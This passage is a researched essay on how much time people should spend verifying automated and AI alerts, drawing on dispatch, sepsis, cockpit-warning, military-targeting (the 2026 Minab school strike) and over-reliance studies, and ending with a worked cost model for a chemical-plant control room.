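The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 points, which was impossible because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. Those arrests were all in calls that the software had flagged, which were probably the clearer ones. Across every call that the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests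 and the software recognised 85.0%.

Dispatchers took almost the same time to recognise an arrest after a visible alert as after a hidden one. Acting on alerts at once would have shortened the 20 seconds between alert and recognition, while stopping to verify them might have lengthened it. Dispatchers seem mostly to have carried on with the call as usual, so the trial isn't evidence that checking used up the time the software gained.

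Dispatchers had good reason to be wary of the alerts, because only 17.8% were correct. Acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sped up the response to many others by roughly 20 seconds. It would also have sent out 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. Whether this is worthwhile may depend on how many ambulances are free.

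### Sepsis alerts

Doctors usually have hours, rather than seconds, to respond to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitored the records of 590,736 patients in five US hospitals and alerted clinicians to possible sepsis. A clinician then had to judge whether the patient had it. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before anyone gave them antibiotics.

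Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports an adjusted difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies that in-hospital mortality fell from about 17.6% to 14.3%.

Prompt confirmation of alerts was not randomly assigned, so the patients who received it may have differed from the others in other ways. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 100 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the confusing ones, but this does not change any patient's risk. On average, 16 of the 120 patients with a prompt confirmation die (13.3%), compared with 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). Prompt confirmation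 appears to cut mortality by more than four percentage points even though it has no effect.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for anything the hospital didn't record, such as how busy the ward was. Bias could also make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is, if clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die.

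The study also doesn't show whether doctors should check sepsis alerts or treat patients without checking. It compared prompt confirmation with late or missing confirmation, and confirming an alert is a check.

Randomised studies provide better evidence that the alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two. In the first, with 598 emergency patients, a hospital combined a sepsis warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, so involving another person evidently didn't slow treatment there. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

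In the second study, at a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, calls the acceleration clinically meaningful, though there was little room for a larger one. Both studies randomised the alert but not how clinicians checked it, so they don't show how long clinicians should spend verifying an alert.

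Inaccurate alerts can take up a lot of clinicians' time. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) contrasts TREWS with the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, with only 12% of its alerts correct. If a doctor needs five minutes to assess each alert, finding one real case takes about 42 minutes.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems across 18 studies. But hospitals often introduce an alert together with other improvements in sepsis care, and comparing deaths before and after can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of those improvements.

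### Why pilots obey a collision warning at once

Pilots have less time than either dispatchers or doctors. The two best-known cockpit warnings, one for other aircraft and one for the ground, are conventional automation. They apply fixed rules that engineers wrote and regulators certified, and they don't learn from data.

The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first announces the traffic. If the danger grows, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

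On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed the conflict late.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic to both crews |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
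| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died. On the cockpit recording, one of the Tupolev's pilots points out that TCAS is telling them to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. The crew had noticed that the two instructions conflicted, but chose to follow the human controller.

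The German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. They also criticised the international rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

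One reason for this rule is that verifying the instruction leaves less time to climb. Suppose the instruction comes 25 seconds before the closest approach. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within about five seconds and then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to build up speed, the aircraft gains 500 feet. If the pilot spends another ten seconds verifying the instruction, it gains only 250 feet.

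A pilot is also unlikely to learn much from a check. At night it is easy to misjudge another aircraft's height and course, and the controller's radar picture is several seconds old. Even a pilot who correctly works out that descending would be safe may be wrong to do it, because the other crew has been told to descend too. Whether either manoeuvre is safe depends on both crews following the same plan.

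Many pilots have not responded as the rule requires. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported that only 13% of responses to climb instructions near Boston were as prompt and strong as the system is designed for. In 63% of cases the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, but radar tracks don't record what pilots checked.

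### Delays after ground-proximity warnings

Airlines began installing ground-proximity warning systems (GPWS) in the 1970s. The early versions measured the height above the ground directly below, so they couldn't detect a mountain ahead, and they often sounded when there was no danger. Pilots learned to check their instruments before pulling up. The resulting delay became familiar enough that DeCelles titled a 1991 paper *The Delayed GPWS Response Syndrome*.

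The cost-benefit rule supports checking a warning that is often false if there is time, but the early systems often didn't leave enough. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, had about 13 seconds between the warning and the impact. They began to climb almost at once but left the speed brakes out, and hit the mountain near its top. They would have had even less chance of clearing it if they had first spent five seconds checking the warning.

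Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, so they can warn earlier, but this helps only if the crew acts on the warning. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was flying through cloud towards Mount Salak. The system warned the crew 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed that the terrain database was faulty and switched the system off. All 45 people on board died.

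Indonesian investigators found in simulations that the crew could still have escaped by acting up to 24 seconds after the first warning. The captain wrongly overrode the warning based on an untested explanation for it, although there was time for a short check, such as asking the controller about high ground. The recordings establish both the missed opportunity and its length.

Some airlines let pilots treat a warning as a caution if it is daylight, the ground is clearly in sight and they can see that there is no danger. A glance out of the window takes a second or two and is fairly reliable. In cloud, a glance doesn't help, so the pilots have to climb first.

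### What is established about the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that more than 100 children were killed, while other reports give about 120. News organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. According to Just Security, the inquiry's main finding was a targeting error caused by outdated coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

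The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Air Force Times, the school had its own website, and satellite images examined by Amnesty International show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

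In this case, about six years were available to check the target. It was a building and could not move, so checking it before the war would not have delayed any strike. The check was also simple. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt it. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images. US doctrine also includes an optional step, called target vetting, to test the accuracy of the intelligence, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it.

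The number of targets may have made checking harder. Anthropic's Claude model, working inside the Maven targeting platform, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If comparing images took ten minutes per target, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 analysts. But analysts could have checked fixed sites already in the database over the weeks before the war.

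Accounts of the AI's role conflict. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed a common kind of human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, along with old imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the findings.

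According to US reports cited by the Chinese news site ifeng in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If this account is right, staff over-relied on Maven by assuming that no warning meant the data had passed a check, when the system may not have been checking it. Most laboratory studies measure whether people accept a wrong recommendation, which this kind of over-reliance doesn't require.

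The published evidence strongly supports the finding that old intelligence led to the strike. It doesn't establish whether Maven put the school on the target list, how long anyone spent approving the strike, or whether a slower approval would have caught the mistake. An officer who spent an hour reviewing the same seven-year-old picture would probably still have approved the strike. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still hadn't released its review in late September.

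### The arguments over speed in targeting

The strike was part of the background to a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, held by the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission as part of its inquiry *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, and that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it. Anna Mysyshyn made her remark about the approval button at this hearing.

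The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Their warning is plausible, but testing it would require records of how people checked each target.

Such records may not exist. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars quotes Central Command's chief technology officer as saying that computer vision had helped to identify threats. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when later asked about civilian deaths in the Iraqi strikes, said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. A military can't calculate a catch rate for AI-assisted strikes unless it knows which strikes used AI.

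The military case for speed is easiest to make for targets that move or shoot, like the launcher in the drone example, because people may die while an analyst waits for a second image. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons but accepts that there is a serious case for AI that processes information faster than any human team. Maven finds targets and matches them with weapons. It also combines radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

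Preparing a strike faster could leave more time for checks. Semafor reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. If a commander has six hours and planning takes ten minutes instead of five hours, almost five more hours are available to check the target for a school. But if commanders use those hours to plan more strikes, each target gets no more attention than before.

Critics fear the second outcome. Responsible Statecraft cites an allegation by +972 Magazine that officers approved targets after a few seconds. The magazine's 2024 investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and described checks of about 20 seconds, often only to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military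 Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until there are rules and guarantees.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, takes a position between these. He argues that Western militaries can't maintain their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, starting by agreeing which judgments must stay human. In British doctrine, his example, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Neither could fully answer their question from the target's identity alone, even if it had been checked perfectly.

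People disagree partly because they have different targets in mind. The argument for speed applies to a launcher preparing to fire, but it is no reason to hurry the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### Does a required check come with time to do it?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets an unusually specific verification rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

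The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as an automatic passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

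Two separate checks can be much better than one. Suppose each verifier rejects 60% of false matches and 2% of correct ones. If they judge independently, 16% of false matches get past both, compared with 40% for one verifier, while the share of correct matches wrongly rejected rises from 2% to about 4%. If the second verifier copies the first, 40% of false matches still get through.

The Act sets no minimum time for either check. Suppose a system at a stadium produces 60 matches an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. If two verifiers both look at every match, each has only one minute per match, so they must rush, fall behind or let people go. Four verifiers would be needed to check every match properly. According to the Act's preamble, the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic logs of the two checks could be enough. Like a click on an approval button,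 such a log doesn't show that anyone had time to compare the faces.

US policy on weapons is less specific. The Defense Department's 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that US delegates rejected the term "human control" at international talks in March 2026. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and have maintained that what counts as appropriate depends on the system and the mission. Human involvement can therefore differ greatly between an air-defence gun firing at an incoming missile and a planned strike on a building.

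The directive also concerns weapon systems, whereas Maven mainly provides recommendations to people who then order strikes. SIPRI (2025) treats autonomous weapons and AI decision support as different categories but finds that both affect the human role in targeting. President Trump said in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America, but that statement doesn't specify what the human has to check.

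Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly require real human control over AI-enabled weapons. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the 2023 directive into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A House bill introduced in July would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

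That requirement might not have saved the school in Minab. The official target database, which is not AI, wrongly listed the building as a military site, so a commander could have complied by comparing Maven's output with the database and still repeated the error. An automated comparison with a current public map, which some targeting experts now propose, would have had a better chance of exposing it. The check has to use evidence that doesn't contain the same mistake, whether a person or a machine collected it.

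Running out of time for a required check also has different effects in different settings. Under the EU rule, an unverified match leads to no action, so some wanted people walk past when staff are short. A similar rule for TCAS would leave two aircraft on a collision course, which is why aviation regulators test the system in advance and tell pilots to obey it. For a military strike, waiting could spare a school or let a launcher fire, so no single time limit would suit every target.

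## How can checks be made quicker without losing their value?

A quicker check isn't an improvement if it misses most of the errors. With the 90% reliable aid, the drone operator's 20-second check catches 80% of the wrong boxes and prevents one error for every 323 seconds of checking. A 10-second check that rejected correct boxes at the same rate would take less time per error prevented only if it caught more than 49% of the wrong boxes. If it caught 35%, it would take 588 seconds to prevent each error.

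Any way of speeding up a check has to be judged by its effect on response time, how many of the AI's errors people catch, and how often they override it when it is right. Few experiments have measured all three.

### Choosing what to check

People reviewing a long chatbot answer first have to decide which statements to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps with this decision. U-Lens lists the most doubtful parts of an AI-written text in order of priority, with a note on what might be wrong with each and how to check it.

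The 18 participants, all regular users of language models, each reviewed two texts written by a small open model as if preparing them for a teammate. They had to make exactly five checks on each text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for the other, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| | Simple labels | U-Lens |
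|---|---|---|
| Time per check, from choosing a method to saving the result | 3.52 minutes | 2.65 minutes |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people judged individual statements better with U-Lens. But U-Lens users probably found more errors, because almost every statement they checked contained one. If people judged sound and faulty statements equally well, five checks would expose about 2.0 errors with the simple labels and 3.5 with U-Lens. Even if accuracy had stayed at 62.5%, U-Lens users would have found about 3.0.

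The tool may have had an advantage in the count of wasted checks. Its developers trained its scoring on judgments by GPT-5.4, and they used the same model to help list the errors in the test texts, although a researcher verified the list. The tool and the list could therefore miss some of the same errors. The developers also left out nearly flawless texts. In a text with only one error, at least four of the five checks would have gone to sound statements regardless of the display.

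Errors that the tool doesn't mark are a bigger worry. If it marks 80% of the errors and a person catches 80% of those, the catch rate for the whole text is only 64%. Mei and colleagues didn't measure this overall rate, but several participants saw the problem. One said there was no way they would verify a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking through the unmarked parts. A quicker precaution would be to use one check in five on a randomly chosen unmarked statement.

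### Thinking or asking before accepting advice

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment on choices about nutrition, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. People had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but the pooled result doesn't show how well each design worked.

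People tended to dislike the designs that most reduced over-reliance. These designs can also slow decisions where the AI is right. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that people saw after the AI produced its output but before they accepted it. In mid-2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

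People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes. But neither group differed significantly from the group with no prompt, so this comparison doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, people were apparently less accurate with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. They also appeared more accurate on faulty drafts than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. The researchers may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions prompt, but confirming this would require rechecking the data. The researchers did not study response time as an outcome.

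*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was a real recognition system that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When people could choose whether to see its answer, they asked for it on 26.5% of pairs and were then more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw its answer.

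In another experiment, people always saw the AI's answer and could also ask for its score of how similar the two faces were. They asked on 12.0% of pairs where the AI was right and 19.9% where it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, only about 12% of requests concerned a wrong answer, so a request was a weak sign of an error. After asking, people followed the AI less often, which lowered their accuracy when it was right and didn't significantly improve it when the AI was wrong.

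The last experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer immediately. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table is calculated from the published shares of each type of decision.

| | Answer shown immediately | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the AI's answer appeared | 100% | 15% |
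| AI errors that people avoided | 72% | 62% |
| Correct AI answers that people went against | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In this experiment, delayed advice had the opposite effect on final decisions. People avoided fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct answers. On about a quarter of the AI's errors, they had already made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to make them reconsider. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer about 16% of the time.

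The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. People had to consider the AI's answer on only 15 pairs in 100, which might save time, but they also had to judge every pair themselves. The researchers didn't analyse response time as an outcome, so we don't know whether people saved time overall.

### Checking before the emergency

Pilots who have to land somewhere other than their destination may have only minutes to choose an airport. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed eight pilots two mock-ups of an aid for this decision. One ranked the available airports after an emergency began, and the other highlighted possible problems, such as storms, throughout the flight.

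Seven of the eight said they would use such an aid only if they could rely on it, and they didn't want to work out during an emergency whether it was right. One said of an aid that might lack important information, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." But six said they would double-check its advice, and five would make their own decision before consulting it. They were therefore willing to check particular advice, but not to reassess whether the aid could be trusted during an emergency.

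Five pilots liked being able to plan ahead during normal flight, but five preferred the ranking mock-up overall and only two preferred the one with continuous hints. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, had reported the opposite preference in preliminary work on the same mock-ups. The pilots seem to have wanted both a ranking and help throughout the flight, and five said they would like a combination.

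Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested that combination with 32 professional pilots in a simulator. One group of eight received recommendations in an emergency, another received highlights throughout the flight, and a third received both. The fourth had no AI support and could open a table of airport information only in an emergency. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning.

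In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both kinds of support chose an airport 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Many of the pilots with both kinds of support had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they could quickly confirm that the aid agreed. They had done some of this work earlier in the flight, when delay did little harm, and the measured time excludes it because timing started when they switched the aid to emergency mode.

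The preparation didn't help in a second scenario, where the destination airport closed but the aircraft had no urgent need to land. Most pilots had prepared for a quick landing nearby, so they had to start again, and decision times were similar in all four groups.

This scenario also tested over-reliance. The aid recommended Hanover but didn't account for the many other flights that would divert there. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with three of the eight with both kinds of support, four with highlights alone and one without AI support. Only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI support was statistically significant. The highlights could also mislead pilots. At Berlin, a good alternative, they marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they knew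 the runways were safe.

The gain in speed and the evidence on over-reliance come from different scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show that pilots decided faster and caught more errors in the same situation. It also provides little evidence about pilots wrongly overriding the aid, because when its advice was acceptable, nearly every pilot chose the airport it favoured, including those who had seen no recommendation.

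Engineers can do some of the checking even earlier by testing an aid before anyone uses it, as regulators do with collision warnings. Suppose testing one type of alert takes ten hours, and operators can then skip a 20-second check each time it appears. The test saves time overall after 1,800 alerts. Operators still have to check whether each alert meets the conditions of the test, but this is usually quicker than checking whether the alert is right. The result holds only for the conditions and the software version that the engineers tested.

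Teams need to agree in advance when they will act immediately and what would make them stop, and to rehearse so that operators recognise those conditions without looking them up. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends routines of this kind, including "plays", which are agreed patterns of action like those in sport. Its guidelines draw on earlier research and two expert workshops, but the researchers didn't measure whether teams that follow them respond faster or make fewer errors.

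### Letting operators experience failures

Training can also change how thoroughly people check. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. They exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training. They then recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked up to verify its diagnoses, and whether participants followed the aid when it was wrong.

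Participants often checked too little, and those who checked least were more likely to accept wrong advice. Experiencing failures in training made people check more, though not always enough. But the researchers don't claim in their summary that the trained group accepted wrong advice less often. More thorough checking would normally take longer, so this kind of training is more a way to improve checks than to speed them up.

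The type of failure that operators experience affects what they learn to check. In a companion experiment with another 24 people, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some participants to faults that the aid failed to report, and only told the others that failures might occur. The first group later monitored the plant more closely and overlooked fewer faults. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they accepted wrong ones just as often. Operators who practise only with missing alerts may therefore learn not to assume that all is well when there is no alert, but still trust the alerts they receive.

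*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that training or instructions can't prevent people from favouring automated advice. This is compatible with the experiments, in which training reduced some failures to check but didn't eliminate them.

The table sets out the evidence for each approach. "Not a main outcome" means that the main findings don't include it.

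| Approach | Response time | Catch rate | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing doubtful statements | Faster | No clear change on checked statements, unknown for the rest | Not a main outcome |
| Prompts before acceptance | Not a main outcome | No clear change from having no prompt | No clear change |
| Showing advice only after a disagreement | Not a main outcome | Lower | Fewer |
| Support throughout a flight, added to recommendations | Probably faster in one of three scenarios | No clear change | Not a main outcome |
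| Experiencing missed faults in training | Not a main outcome | More missed faults noticed, no more wrong advice caught | Not a main outcome |

### A policy for one control room

A control room can combine several of these approaches by deciding in advance how much checking each kind of alert needs. Suppose an AI monitors a chemical plant for gas leaks and recommends either closing one valve or shutting down the whole plant. The numbers in this example are invented. The operators follow three rules:

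- Act immediately if two separate detectors agree and the AI recommends closing a valve. Of these alerts, 98% are real.
- Make one quick check if only one detector has gone off. The operator looks at a camera for up to ten seconds, and closes the valve if the picture doesn't settle the question. Of these alerts, 20% are real.
- Escalate if the AI recommends a shutdown, or if an alert fits neither description. The operator closes the valve first, then calls a supervisor, who has five minutes to decide. Of the shutdown recommendations, 60% are right.

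The quick check catches 80% of false alerts and rejects 2% of real ones. The supervisor catches 95% of false alerts and rejects 0.5% of real ones. Closing a valve needlessly costs $2,000, ignoring a real leak costs $50,000, and each second of delay during a real leak costs $100. A needless shutdown costs $200,000, and refusing a necessary one costs $1 million. Each second of delay in deciding on a shutdown costs only $10, because the valve is already closed.

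For an alert from one detector, the quick check costs $720 on average: $320 for false alerts that get through, $200 for real leaks that the operator rejects and $200 for delay. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

| Average cost per alert | Act immediately | Quick check | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, close a valve | $40 | $1,968 | $29,647 |
| One detector, close a valve | $1,600 | $720 | $6,130 |
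| Shut down the plant | $80,000 | $28,060 | $8,800 |

Each response is the cheapest for one kind of alert and much more expensive for at least one other. If 100 alerts consist of 30 from two detectors, 60 from one detector and 10 shutdown recommendations, the policy costs about $132,000. Quickly checking every alert would cost about $383,000, and acting immediately on every alert would cost about $897,000.

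Closing the valve makes the five-minute review affordable. If the valve stayed open, each second of delay would still cost $100, and escalating a shutdown recommendation would cost $25,000 instead of $8,800. A team that wants more time for a check can therefore look for a quick, reversible action that makes waiting less harmful.

### What if operators misclassify an alert?

An operator in a hurry may put an alert in the wrong group, and the cases the AI handles poorly may also be the hardest to classify. Because a policy with three responses requires sorting, it gives the operator an extra way to make a mistake that a rule to check everything avoids.

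The operator shouldn't have to do most of the sorting, because software can count the detectors and read which action the AI recommends without judging whether the leak is real. The plant can also prevent the most expensive mistake, an immediate shutdown, by requiring the supervisor's key. Even without the key requirement, the policy would cost less than checking everything unless operators wrongly acted immediately on more than about 35% of shutdown recommendations.

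Confusing the two kinds of valve alert is much less serious. Acting immediately on an alert from one detector adds $880 to the average cost, and checking an alert from two detectors adds $1,928. The reliability figures don't have to be exact either, because acting immediately on valve alerts is cheaper than a quick check as long as at least 45% of them are real.

This reply is weaker if the facts used for sorting are wrong. Two detectors with the same calibration fault can agree on a leak that doesn't exist, and the software would count them as independent. Engineers can look for such faults by investigating a random sample of the immediate closures afterwards, when delay does almost no harm. They can suspend the rule if too many were false alarms.

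The policy also doesn't cover leaks that the AI never reports, because it applies only after an alert. Operators would still have to check the gauges themselves from time to time, and experiencing missed faults in training would help them do this.
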